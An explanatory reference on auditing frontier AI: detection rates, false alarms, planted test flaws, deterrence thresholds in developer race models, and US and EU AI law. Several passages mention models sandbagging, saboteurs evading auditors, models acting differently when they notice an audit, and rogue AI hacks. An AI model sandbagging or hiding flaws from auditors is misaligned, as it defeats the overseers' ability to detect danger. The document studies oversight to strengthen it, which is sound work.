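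| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

When a system is 0.2 units past the threshold, the auditor with r = 1 misses it more than four times out of five, while the auditor with r = 5 usually catches it. At a full unit past, even the weaker auditor probably catches it. Auditor quality therefore matters most for systems that are only slightly too dangerous, and a test that uses only gross flaws may not reveal any difference between a good auditor and a poor one.

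By the formula, catching 90% of systems at a distance of 0.2 requires a sensitivity r of about 11.5, more than double the value that catches 63%. If sensitivity rises in proportion to spending, which is roughly what Bova and colleagues assume, going from 63% to 90% costs more than reaching 63% in the first place.

They use two measures of how badly testing can fail. **Bias** is the average gap between the auditor's estimate and the truth. The highest danger an auditor finds cannot exceed the highest danger that exists, so the estimate is too low on average. With constant sensitivity, the shortfall soon settles at 1/r, which is 1 unit for r = 1 and 0.2 units for r = 5. An auditor that knew its own r could add the shortfall back, but auditors normally report what they found.

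**Lag** is how far AI systems advance past the threshold before anyone notices. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as another. The average lag is 0.5 units with the better tests and 1.5 with the worse ones, and there is a chance of just under 10% that the worse tests miss the crossing entirely.

The results get much worse if the auditor runs out of hard enough tests. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 soon after the threshold, the weaker auditor's chance of never noticing rises to about 40%. This scenario is uncomfortably close to METR's position in June 2026, when it had too few hard tasks to find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5.

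Bova and colleagues recommend that an auditor divide its budget between tests near today's best systems and tests at and above the threshold. With only the tests at and above the threshold, the auditor would see little of the approach to it, and the crossing would come as a surprise. But one sudden jump can carry a system past every test near today's best systems, so those aren't enough on their own either. They also recommend starting early, because an auditor that starts late has less time to build the same tests and less idea of where to aim them.

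The model leaves out false alarms and puts all dangers on one scale, although a system may be excellent at cyberattacks and poor at biology. It also treats the tests as independent, so failing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. That assumption is wrong if a system is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, because it may then fail every test for dangerous capabilities for the same reason. In that case, adding more tests of the same kind would barely help.

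Nobody has measured r for a real set of tests either. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that r would be difficult to infer from them. Blind tests could help if researchers planted flaws of several sizes and recorded how quickly the detection rate rose with size. They would first need to agree on a scale, since a distance of 0.2 means nothing without a defined unit.

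### How little a small trial proves

Suppose an auditor finds 6 of 10 planted flaws. The best single guess is that d = 0.6, but an auditor with a true rate of 0.4 or 0.8 could easily get the same score. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of such trials. For 6 out of 10, the interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.88, so the auditor may be missing anywhere from about an eighth to three-quarters of all flaws. Any detection rate a government might require for deterrence could well lie inside that interval.

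If the auditor catches 60 out of 100 flaws, the interval for its detection rate narrows to about 0.50 to 0.70. Testing with ten times as many flaws makes the interval only about three times narrower, because precision improves with the square root of the number of flaws.

The same calculation applied to the experiments above gives these intervals:

- Three saboteurs caught out of three, as in Treutlein's test, fits any true detection rate above 0.29. No alarms on two clean models fits a false alarm rate as high as 0.84.
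- Three successful teams out of four, as in the exercise by Marks and colleagues, gives 0.19 to 0.99.
- Seven planted behaviours found out of ten, by Anthropic's open-ended agent, gives 0.35 to 0.93.

Repeating an audit of the same system adds less information than it seems to. Liu and Yang ran 72 audits of flawed models, but the three audits of each model always agreed, so they calculated their interval of 80% to 99% as if they had run only 24. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 investigations with each set of tools, but these covered only 14 behaviours. In the extreme case where all the investigations of a behaviour succeeded or failed together, the 58% success rate would amount to about 8 out of 14, with an interval of 29% to 82%. The actual uncertainty is smaller, but 896 is certainly the wrong sample size for estimating how the agent would do on a new behaviour.

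Estimating a detection rate of about 0.6 to within five percentage points requires testing the auditor on about 370 separate flaws. A human team that spent two weeks on each would need 14 years, and its skills and the models would have changed long before it finished. Only AI auditors can do this many audits. Their detection rates may not apply to human teams, since Shenoy and colleagues found that people and AI auditors caught partly different flaws. This limitation will matter less as AI agents do more of the auditing.

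A small trial is still worth running because it can expose a very bad auditor. An auditor who finds none of 10 planted flaws almost certainly has a true detection rate below 0.31. That result would be enough to disqualify an auditor who only reruns published tests, which is probably the most urgent use for such a trial.

### What a clean report is worth

How likely a system is to be safe after passing an audit depends on the share of systems that were unsafe to begin with as well as on the detection rate, so knowing the detection rate exactly is not enough.

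Suppose an auditor with d = 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 10% reviews 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe. It flags 60 of the unsafe systems and passes 40. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe systems and passes the other 810. Of the 850 systems that pass, 40 are unsafe, or about 4.7%, which is roughly half the 10% rate before the audit. Of the 150 systems it flags, only 60, or 40%, are unsafe.

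In symbols, where p is the share of unsafe systems and f is the false alarm rate:

risk after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

share of alarms that are right = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The next table applies these formulas to five auditors, keeping p at 10%. The rates in the second row come from Shenoy's human auditors, and those in the other rows are invented.

| Auditor | d | f | Risk after a pass | Alarms that are right |
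|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely looks | 0.10 | 0.02 | 9.3% | 36% |
| Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors | 0.51 | 0.31 | 7.3% | 15% |
| The example above | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4.7% | 40% |
| Skilled | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.2% | 50% |
| Skilled and careful | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.1% | 83% |

A pass from an auditor who barely looks lowers the risk that a system is unsafe only from 10% to 9.3%. An auditor with a false alarm rate of 10% needs a detection rate of about 0.92 to lower that risk to 1%. No test on frontier models has come close to establishing a rate that high for subtle flaws.

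Between the last two rows, reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more reliable but hardly changes how reliable a pass is. If most alarms are false, a developer facing a launch date will find it easy to dismiss a correct one. Bova and colleagues list this kind of motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. In the example above, a regulator that acted on every alarm would also slow down more safe developers than unsafe ones.

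Alarms become less reliable as unsafe systems become rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of research projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of their auditors' alarms would point to real sabotage, so investigators would have to check around 60 alarms, on average, to find one real case.

Auditing every flagged system a second time removes most false alarms, but it can also clear unsafe systems that the first audit caught. Suppose a second auditor with the same rates and independent errors examines the 150 flagged systems. It flags 36 of the 60 unsafe ones and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so 80% of the systems flagged twice are unsafe. But if passing the second audit is enough to clear a system, 24 of the unsafe systems that the first auditor caught are cleared, and the overall detection rate falls from 0.60 to 0.36. The second auditor should therefore investigate the specific concern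 that the first one raised, rather than repeat the audit and accept the better result.

Giving more auditors a chance to raise an alarm makes it more likely that a flaw is caught. Shenoy and colleagues scored auditors on how well they identified each flaw, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. The average score was 22% for one human audit, 34% for the best of two and 47% when they pooled every human audit of a project. Pooling also collects everyone's wrong guesses, and these scores assume that somebody can pick out the right ones. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any human or AI auditor.

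### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

All these calculations assume that an auditor catches real flaws about as often as planted ones. There is reason to doubt this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which compares tools for explaining what models do, says it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours transfer to natural ones.

Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model extra, narrow training. This can leave traces that a naturally occurring flaw wouldn't, which makes the planted flaw too easy to find. It can also damage the model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published collections of such models. In one, the models kept only 86% of the original model's chat-quality score, and their reasoning looked much less natural. Retraining them with a different method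 improved both measures. In both collections, the closer a model stayed to the original, the better one common interpretability tool revealed the planted behaviour.

The method used to train a flaw into a model can affect an auditor's success rate more than the auditing tool does. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Switching from plain chat to the best tool raised the overall rate only from 35.5% to 58.0%. Whoever prepares the test can therefore double an auditor's measured success rate, perhaps unintentionally. A fair test should include flaws planted in several ways, and every auditor in a comparison should face the same set.

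Real flaws are also likely to be harder to catch than planted ones. A developer tests its own model first and fixes what it finds, so the outside auditor sees mainly the flaws that escaped. Deliberate concealment would make the remaining flaws even harder to catch. Shenoy and colleagues asked their saboteur to predict which attacks would be hardest to catch, and no human or AI auditor identified any part of the two that the saboteur rated hardest. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the average catch rate over all planted flaws is a poor guide to the rate for flaws an adversary would choose.

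Some problems are omissions, such as a test that the developer never ran. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested how well an AI system could find flaws in studies of climate policy. The system caught 86% to 91% of flaws that were visible in the evidence, but only 45% of flaws where the necessary evidence was missing. In those cases it usually answered "unknown". A safety auditor should probably treat "unknown" as a reason to demand more evidence, because otherwise a developer would do better by leaving out a test than by reporting a bad result.

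Shenoy's auditors also knew that half the projects were sabotaged, so they kept looking. But an auditor whose last twenty clients were all fine may not look as hard at the next one.

Finally, a model may behave differently in an audit because the test looks artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that automated audit conversations passed for real use only 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real instructions, tools and code to work with. The models didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the realistic version, which is mildly reassuring, but a model with something to hide might change its behavior.

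Most of these differences make real flaws harder to find than planted ones, so it's safest to treat a detection rate from a blind test as an upper limit for subtle problems. To help narrow the gap, a company that discovers a real flaw in one of its models months after release could keep that version and later give it to auditors who haven't heard about the flaw. There would be few such cases, but they would be realistic because the flaws weren't planted.

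### Why few incidents prove little

Even if audits find few unsafe systems and few incidents follow, a government can't conclude that its audits work. The auditors may have found few unsafe systems because there were few to find, or because they are bad at finding them.

Suppose two countries each audit 1,000 systems. In the first, good auditors have made developers careful, so only 20 systems are unsafe, and the auditors catch 90% of them, or 18. In the second, developers know the auditors are weak, so 180 systems are unsafe, and the auditors catch 10% of them, also 18. Both countries publish the same result, 18 unsafe systems found in 1,000 audits, but the auditors miss 2 unsafe systems in the first country and 162 in the second.

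Incidents would eventually reveal the difference between the two, but for the most serious risks that would be too late. A dangerous capability can also go unused for a long time before someone exploits it.

If new systems seem safe but testing was limited, Bova and colleagues would infer that the risks are underestimated, perhaps badly. If well-funded tests show danger rising slowly and steadily, they think the estimates may be about right. The hardest case is when danger seems to level off while funding for new tests is falling, because either a real slowdown or worsening tests could explain it. The approach they advise for the steady case would help here too. They suggest writing down in advance what new tests near the threshold should show if current estimates are right, and what they should show if the estimates are too low, and then running the tests.

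Planted flaws offer another way out, because they measure d separately from the number of unsafe systems. Once a government knows d and f, it can work backwards from the share of systems that auditors flag:

share of unsafe systems = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the earlier example the auditor flagged 15% of systems, so the formula gives (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 10%, which is correct. But suppose the government's only evidence for d is that the auditor found 6 of 10 planted flaws. Even if the government knew the false alarm rate exactly, it could only estimate that between 6% and 31% of systems are unsafe, the range it gets by putting the two ends of that interval, 0.88 and 0.26, into the formula.

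## Calculating how strong an audit must be to deter unsafe deployment

Whether a detection rate of 0.6 is enough to deter unsafe deployment depends on how much a developer gains from it and how much the developer loses if caught.

### One developer and a fine

Take a single developer deciding whether to skip a safety precaution. If the auditor misses this, the developer gains G. If the auditor catches it, the developer loses L. With a detection rate of d, skipping the precaution is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average, and being safe is worth zero. The audit therefore deters the developer when

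d > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the auditor has to catch more than half of unsafe developers.

Suppose that skipping the precaution brings a launch forward by a few weeks, which is worth $100 million. This figure is an assumption, and it may well be too low for the largest developers. The fines in California and New York are small by comparison. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The New York maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million (Orrick, 2026), but an amendment brought them close to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for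 developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The next table applies the formula to each maximum. The thresholds and all other calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.

| Maximum fine | Loss if caught | Detection rate needed, for a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California, or New York for a first violation | $1 million | 0.990 |
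| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.971 |
| New York before the amendment, first violation | $10 million | 0.909 |
| New York before the amendment, later violation | $30 million | 0.769 |
| EU, developer with $1 billion turnover | $30 million | 0.769 |
| EU, developer with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | 0.250 |

Auditors' detection rate for subtle flaws is far below 0.99, and even 0.99 is enough only if a caught developer also gives up the $100 million, as the formula assumes. This happens if the auditor stops the launch. If the fine arrives after the launch, the developer keeps its gain, and the fine deters it only if d times the fine is more than $100 million. A $1 million fine can't meet that condition at any detection rate, but the $300 million EU fine could if the auditor caught more than a third of unsafe developers.

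A developer could commit several violations at once, but it would take 100 of them for California's fines to equal the assumed gain. L also includes the cost of lost customers and private lawsuits, which probably matter more than the fines. If a scandal costs the developer $100 million, the threshold is about 0.5 with or without the state fine.

The two state laws are also poorly suited to deterring unsafe deployment because neither makes releasing a dangerous model a violation. Both penalize failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking the developer's own safety framework. A developer with a lax framework can therefore release a dangerous model and still comply. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1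 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The maximum fine for one violation is a thousandth of that $1 billion. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### A race between two developers

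So far G, the gain from being fast, has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the other developers do. A careful company may lose the whole market to a careless one, so it might skip precautions it would take if its rivals took them too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled this as a race, and Bova later added auditors to the model.

Two developers race to build a major AI capability, and the first to finish wins a prize worth B. A developer that takes every precaution needs time W. One that skips them works s times as fast, so with s = 1.5 it needs two-thirds of the time. It also risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings, and p is the chance that no disaster happens. An auditor catches each unsafe developer with probability d, and the auditor or the government then slows the caught developer to a fraction φ of the safe speed. With φ = 0 it is out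 of the race, and with φ = 1 it loses only its speed advantage.

The payoffs below are averages per unit of time, in units of B/W. A developer that wins the prize sooner earns more per unit of time, so an unsafe winner earns s, while a safe winner earns 1. The payoffs leave out the cost of precautions and the income from products sold during the race because both are small if the prize is big enough.

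| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | d/(1 + φ) |
| Unsafe | Safe | ps(1 − d) + dφ/(1 + φ) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | ps(1 − d²)/2 + d²φ/(2(1 + φ)) |

Two safe developers run at the same speed, so each wins half the time.

A safe developer with an unsafe rival loses unless the auditor catches the rival, which happens with probability d. If the rival is caught, the safe developer moves at speed 1 and the rival at speed φ. The safe developer's chance of winning is then its share of the total speed, 1/(1 + φ), which is 1 if φ = 0, 2/3 if φ = 0.5 and 1/2 if φ = 1.

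An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins if the auditor misses it, which happens with probability 1 − d. It then earns the prize at speed s and keeps it with probability p, so this case contributes ps(1 − d) to its expected payoff. If the auditor catches it, it can still win from behind, with probability φ/(1 + φ). The payoff in this case doesn't depend on s or p, because the developer has lost its speed and presumably has to follow the precautions from then on.

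When both developers are unsafe, the auditor catches both with probability d². Otherwise, a developer that wasn't caught continues at full speed and wins. Each developer is equally likely to win, which gives the term ps(1 − d²)/2. The last term is the small payoff they share if the auditor catches both.

This table includes an s in the third row that Bova's printed version leaves out. Omitting it would lower the calculated detection rate needed in the example below from 0.41 to 0.26. Bova also printed two conditions on p the wrong way round, so that developers seem to become safer as disasters become less likely. Han and colleagues' original has the s and the opposite inequalities, which make sense because a developer that expects no disaster has more reason to be reckless.

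### The dilemma zone

Without an auditor, d is 0 and the four payoffs become 1/2, 0, ps and ps/2. The payoffs then depend only on ps, an unsafe developer's speed multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster.

If society's interest is just the sum of the developers' earnings, two safe developers are better for society than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > ps/2, that is, when ps < 1.

What developers actually do is a separate question. Han and colleagues assume that they mostly copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something different. Over time such a population tends to settle on the **risk-dominant** choice, which is the one that pays more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To find it, add up each choice's payoffs against the two kinds of rival:

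- safe: 1/2 + 0 = 1/2
- unsafe: ps + ps/2 = 3ps/2

Being safe is risk-dominant only when ps is less than 1/3. In the dilemma zone, where ps is between 1/3 and 1, society would be better off with safe developers, but competition makes them unsafe.

With s = 1.5, the zone covers risks of disaster from 33% to 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without an audit, because they would probably lose everything. Below 33%, even society gains from speed. A 5% chance of disaster would alarm most governments, but it is well below the zone because the only harm counted so far is harm to the developer.

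The zone also depends on a big prize being close. Han and colleagues found that if the prize is far away and developers rely mainly on income earned along the way, most of them become safe without intervention. Developers can then be more careful than society would like. Given how fast AI is improving, a short race with a close prize seems to describe frontier developers better today.

### How high the detection rate has to be

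With an auditor, being safe is risk-dominant when

1/2 + d/(1 + φ) > ps(1 − d) + dφ/(1 + φ) + ps(1 − d²)/2 + d²φ/(2(1 + φ))

The lowest d that satisfies this is the deterrence threshold.

Bova's main example has s = 1.5, a 60% risk of disaster (p = 0.4) and φ = 0.5, so ps = 0.6. Without an audit, the safe payoffs add up to 0.5 and the unsafe ones to 0.9, so developers act unsafely. At d = 0.41, the safe payoffs are 0.500 and 0.273, a total of 0.773. The unsafe ones are 0.491 and 0.278, a total of about 0.768. The safe total is now slightly higher, so the threshold for d is about 0.41.

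At the upper edge of the zone, where ps = 1, the inequality with φ = 0.5 simplifies to d² + 4d > 3, so the threshold for d is √7 − 2, or about 0.65. The same method gives the rest of this table.

| ps | Caught developer barred (φ = 0) | Slowed to half speed (φ = 0.5) | Loses only its lead (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
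| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Bova recommends a detection rate of around 0.6 for φ = 0.5, chosen to make developers safe across the whole dilemma zone and not much beyond it. This is close to the threshold of 0.65 at the edge of the zone. Most of the difference arises because the paper's printed table gives a small payoff to two unsafe developers who are both caught, while a footnote sets their payoff to zero. Using zero lowers the threshold to 0.61.

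Risk dominance is a reasonable test for a large group of companies that imitate one another. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, and each of them can ask a simpler question: if everyone else is safe, would it pay to be the only one that isn't? When ps is above 1/2, the answer is no only if

d > (ps − 1/2) / (ps − φ/(1 + φ))

At the edge of the zone this gives 0.50 for φ = 0, 0.75 for φ = 0.5 and 1.00 for φ = 1, all higher than the thresholds in the table. With d = 0.65 and φ = 0.5, a lone cheat earns 0.57, compared with 0.50 for a safe developer. Outcomes in which one company is safe and the other isn't are common at the edge of the zone, where with φ = 0.5 they occur at every detection rate from 0.58 to 0.75. Bova mentions these outcomes but sets them aside as rare. For a handful of companies that track each other's moves closely, 0.75 is probably the better target.

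When φ = 1, the only sanction is to remove the cheat's lead, so a caught cheat ends up in the same position as if it had been safe all along. Only an auditor that never misses could deter it, because it has nothing to lose by trying.

### Trading detection against sanctions

A government that can't get better auditors can punish more heavily. In the single-developer formula, the loss needed to deter is G(1 − d)/d. For a gain of $100 million, that comes to:

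- $900 million if the auditor catches 10% of unsafe developers
- $100 million if it catches 50%
- about $11 million if it catches 90%

In the race, slowing the cheat down works in the same way, but its speed can't be cut below zero. At the edge of the zone, even a complete ban needs a detection rate of 0.45. If auditors can't reach that rate, the government would have to add a penalty worse than losing the race, such as very large fines or personal liability for executives.

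Bova thinks complete bans are implausible for companies that are well established in their market, citing Microsoft, which lost antitrust cases and still operates in the same markets. Additional security checks that slow a company down are easier to impose, so Bova settles on φ = 0.5 and would reserve shutdowns for truly reckless behavior. That value seems realistic, but it raises the detection rate needed at the edge of the zone from 0.45 to 0.65.

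False alarms are another reason not to rely on harsh sanctions. Suppose an auditor wrongly flags safe developers at a rate f, and they suffer the same loss L. Being safe is then no longer free, and the condition for a single developer becomes

d > (G + fL) / (G + L)

For the human auditors in the sabotage experiment described earlier (d = 0.51, f = 0.31), the loss has to be about 2.5 times the gain. If the auditors raised no false alarms, a loss slightly smaller than the gain would be enough. False alarms raise the required loss because a developer has less reason to behave well if it may be penalized anyway.

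### Races with more than two developers

Six companies signed the White House Accord, and a race between six is harder to make safe than a race between two. Han and colleagues show that without audits, N developers are safe only when

ps < 1 / (N × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

The lower edge of the zone is ps = 1/3 with two developers and about 0.07 with six. At s = 1.5, six developers would therefore be careful on their own only if the risk of disaster were above 95%. The upper edge stays at ps = 1. The zone grows with the number of developers because one reckless company can beat all the others, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

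Extending the detection thresholds to more developers is fairly simple if the government bars every developer the auditor catches (φ = 0) and the auditor catches each one independently. When j of the N developers are unsafe, a safe one can win only if the auditor catches all j, which has probability d^j, and it then has an equal chance with the other safe developers. An unsafe one earns ps(1 − d^j)/j on average. Being safe is risk-dominant when

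sum of d^j/(N − j) for j = 0 to N − 1 > ps × sum of (1 − d^j)/j for j = 1 to N

| Number of developers | Threshold at ps = 0.6 | Threshold at ps = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Six | 0.69 | 0.77 |

An auditor good enough for two developers may therefore be far too weak for six, even with the harshest sanction in the model. Careful companies gain nothing if the auditor catches four reckless rivals and misses the fifth. This makes the two-developer thresholds, including Bova's 0.6, too low for frontier AI. Bova's simulation has 50 AI companies, but they race in pairs, so it doesn't include this effect.

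### When an auditor catches too much

If the detection rate is well above the threshold, developers may act safely even where society would gain from speed. Bova calls this overregulation and illustrates it with language models, assuming a 50% risk of disaster from misinformation and a speed advantage of 4. These values give ps = 2, which is outside the dilemma zone. Two unsafe developers would earn 1 each, compared with 1/2 each for two safe ones.

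With φ = 0.5, an auditor with a detection rate above about 0.83 would make both developers act safely, which would halve their payoffs. An auditor with a rate of 0.65 wouldn't deter them, but it would still slow down any it caught, and the average payoff would fall from 1 to about 0.65. In this example, either audit does more harm than good if only the developers' payoffs count.

How often this happens depends heavily on which cases we consider plausible. Bova measures the average effect of audits by treating every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under that assumption, society prefers speed in 60% of cases, and only 27% are in the dilemma zone. If skipping precautions at most doubles a developer's speed, society prefers speed in 31% of cases, and 46% are in the zone. Skipping safety tests surely doesn't make a frontier developer five times as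 fast, so Bova's average probably exaggerates the danger of overregulation.

Bova suggests softening the sanctions if auditors ever become too good at catching unsafe systems. Skipping some audits at random would lower the detection rate, but it would leave real problems in place, whereas a lenient sanction can still require the developer to fix what the auditor found. For now, auditors are much more likely to slow AI down needlessly by wrongly flagging safe systems than by catching too many unsafe ones.

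### Harm to people outside the race

The biggest omission from the calculation so far is the harm to people with no stake in the race. A disaster caused by frontier AI could kill them, and the developer would bear only a small part of that loss.

Bova added such harm to the model and found that audits become clearly worthwhile when the harm is large, for example 20% of the benefit to society of having the new capabilities as soon as possible. In the 2023 version of the work, Bova points out that the harm doesn't change how developers respond to audits, because it doesn't reduce their own payoffs. It therefore affects how many developers society should want to deter, but not the detection rate needed to deter a given developer.

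Suppose a disaster costs outsiders H times the value of the prize, and each race between unsafe developers carries one such risk. Society then prefers safety when

s × [p − (1 − p)H] < 1

In the language-model example, with s = 4 and p = 0.5, society prefers safety when H is more than 0.5. Society then needs a detection rate above 0.83, which was overregulation in the earlier case.

For a prize of $100 billion and a disaster that costs outsiders $1 trillion, H is 10. With a speed advantage of s = 4, a 7% risk of disaster is enough to make safety the better choice. But at that risk, a developer with four times the speed is very hard to deter. The threshold is 0.91 if a caught developer drops to half speed and 0.82 if it has to leave the race. As before, the advantage of 4 is probably too high, and a smaller one would lower both thresholds.

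Most worries about frontier AI concern disasters that are unlikely and would mainly hurt outsiders. These are the cases where a developer has the most to gain from speed and the least reason of its own to be careful, so they need the best auditors and a target above 0.6.

Han and colleagues find that, in a short race, developers are no more careful when a disaster would also hurt their competitors, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. Bova models the shared risk differently and finds that it makes audits more effective, provided that the companies recognise the risk.

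### Known risks, visible auditors and enforceable sanctions

The thresholds apply when everyone knows the risk. In practice, a developer acts on its own estimate, and the people who run an AI company may be too optimistic. In the example with s = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, the true risk was 60% and the threshold was 0.41. If the developer believes the risk is only 10%, the threshold rises to 0.74. An auditor can therefore deter unsafe deployment both by catching developers and by publishing convincing evidence of danger that corrects their estimates.

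The government doesn't know the risk either, so it can't be sure whether developers are in the dilemma zone. Bova connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, by which time it is hard to control. Waiting for better estimates is a poor response if outsiders would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

Developers must also be able to see how good their auditor is, because deterrence depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Suppose skilled auditors catch 60% of unsafe developers, unskilled ones catch none, and a developer can't tell which kind it will get. The average detection rate then reaches 41% only if about two-thirds of auditors are skilled.

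The least realistic assumption is that the authorities act on everything auditors find. If they act on only a share e of findings, the effective detection rate is d × e. With e = 0.5, the detection rate needed to deter unsafe deployment rises from 0.41 to 0.81. At the edge of the zone, with φ = 0.5, even a perfect auditor fails to deter if the authorities ignore more than about a third of its findings.

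Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act punishes developers by slowing them down. According to Orrick, the RAISE Act originally prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek a court order to stop a violation. Its current section on violations provides only for fines. A developer that pays the fine keeps its full speed, so the fine is an even weaker sanction than φ = 1.

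Prosecutors can use other laws, as California is now doing. SB 53 didn't cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026, after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*) and sued on 15 November. The state claims that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). If the state wins, the case could cost OpenAI far more than an SB 53 fine, and the prospect of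 similar lawsuits may already deter other developers more than the fines do.

The case also shows how slow sanctions can be. About three months passed between the announcement of an investigation and the lawsuit, and a judgment may take years. In the race model, the sanction takes effect immediately. Suppose instead that an unsafe developer with s = 1.5 runs at full speed until the sanction arrives and at half the safe speed afterwards. If the sanction comes halfway through the time a safe developer needs, the unsafe developer has already done three-quarters of the work, and the two finish together. If it comes any later, the unsafe developer wins despite being caught. For audits to deter anyone in a fast race, the government needs the power to pause a release within days or weeks, before the court case.

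### Repeated audits and shared blind spots

When one audit is too weak, one remedy is to do several. If each audit independently has probability d of catching an unsafe system, the chance that at least one of n audits catches it is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. Two audits that each have a detection rate of 0.41, the threshold in Bova's example, would together reach 0.65, the threshold at the edge of the zone.

Auditors who use the same tests and the same kind of access tend to miss the same things, though. Let u be the share of unsafe systems that none of them can detect. The combined detection rate is then

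(1 − u) × [1 − (1 − d/(1 − u))ⁿ]

This never rises above 1 − u, however many audits there are. The next table compares independent audits with audits that share a blind spot of 40%. In both cases, a single audit catches 40% of unsafe systems. A blind spot of that size is plausible, since about 40% of the flaws in the sabotage experiment were not fully diagnosed by any auditor.

| Number of audits | Independent | With a shared blind spot of 40% |
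|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

With the blind spot, the second audit still helps considerably, but the third adds only about five percentage points, and the fourth and fifth together add two. Each extra audit also adds false alarms. If each audit wrongly flags 10% of safe systems and its errors are independent, five audits together wrongly flag 41% of them.

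Money for a third audit is therefore better spent on a different kind of audit. If two teams have already tested a model's behavior, a third could examine its weights or interview the staff who trained it. A developer that knows the auditors' usual tests can also move its riskiest work into the blind spot, which makes u larger than it would be for accidental flaws.

If the blind spot can't be reduced, no number of audits reaches the 0.65 needed at the edge of the zone with φ = 0.5. If caught developers have to leave the race, 0.45 is enough, and two audits reach it. For two developers, a credible threat of exclusion would therefore achieve more than any number of extra audits of the same kind.

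## How developers adapt to audits they know to be weak

In Bova's model, a developer that can tell a strong auditor from a weak one can follow a conditional strategy of taking precautions under the strong auditor and skipping them under the weak one. In the dilemma zone, this does at least as well as always or never taking precautions, because the developer avoids a likely sanction from the strong auditor and isn't slowed by precautions under the weak one.

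How much harm it does for developers to know which auditors are weak depends on how many auditors are skilled. In the earlier example, developers who can't tell skilled auditors from unskilled ones are deterred only if at least about two-thirds of auditors are skilled. Suppose one auditor checks both developers in a race, and half of all auditors are skilled. Then half the races are safe if developers can see which kind of auditor they have, and none are safe if they can't. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

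When 80% of auditors are skilled, the result reverses. Developers who can't tell skilled auditors from unskilled ones all act safely, while developers who can tell act unsafely in the 20% of races with an unskilled auditor. Skilled frontier auditors are scarce today, so for now governments should probably want developers to know which auditors are skilled.

Real developers can only partly follow the conditional strategy. A company that learns who its auditor is can drop a week of testing, but it can't build secure servers or hire a safety team that quickly. If developers do adapt to weak auditors, the first signs should appear in testing, paperwork and release dates.

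### What a developer can see and control

A developer usually knows more about its auditor than the public does. It sees who the auditor sends, how many people come and how long they stay. It can read the auditor's methods and past reports, and an honest report lists what the auditor couldn't establish, which helps the next client as well as other readers. The developer also sees what the auditor requests, so if nobody asks for the training logs, it knows that nobody will find what is in them.

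The developer also controls much of the audit, including its scope, its timing, what the auditor may see and what the public may read. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a METR review that they call relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

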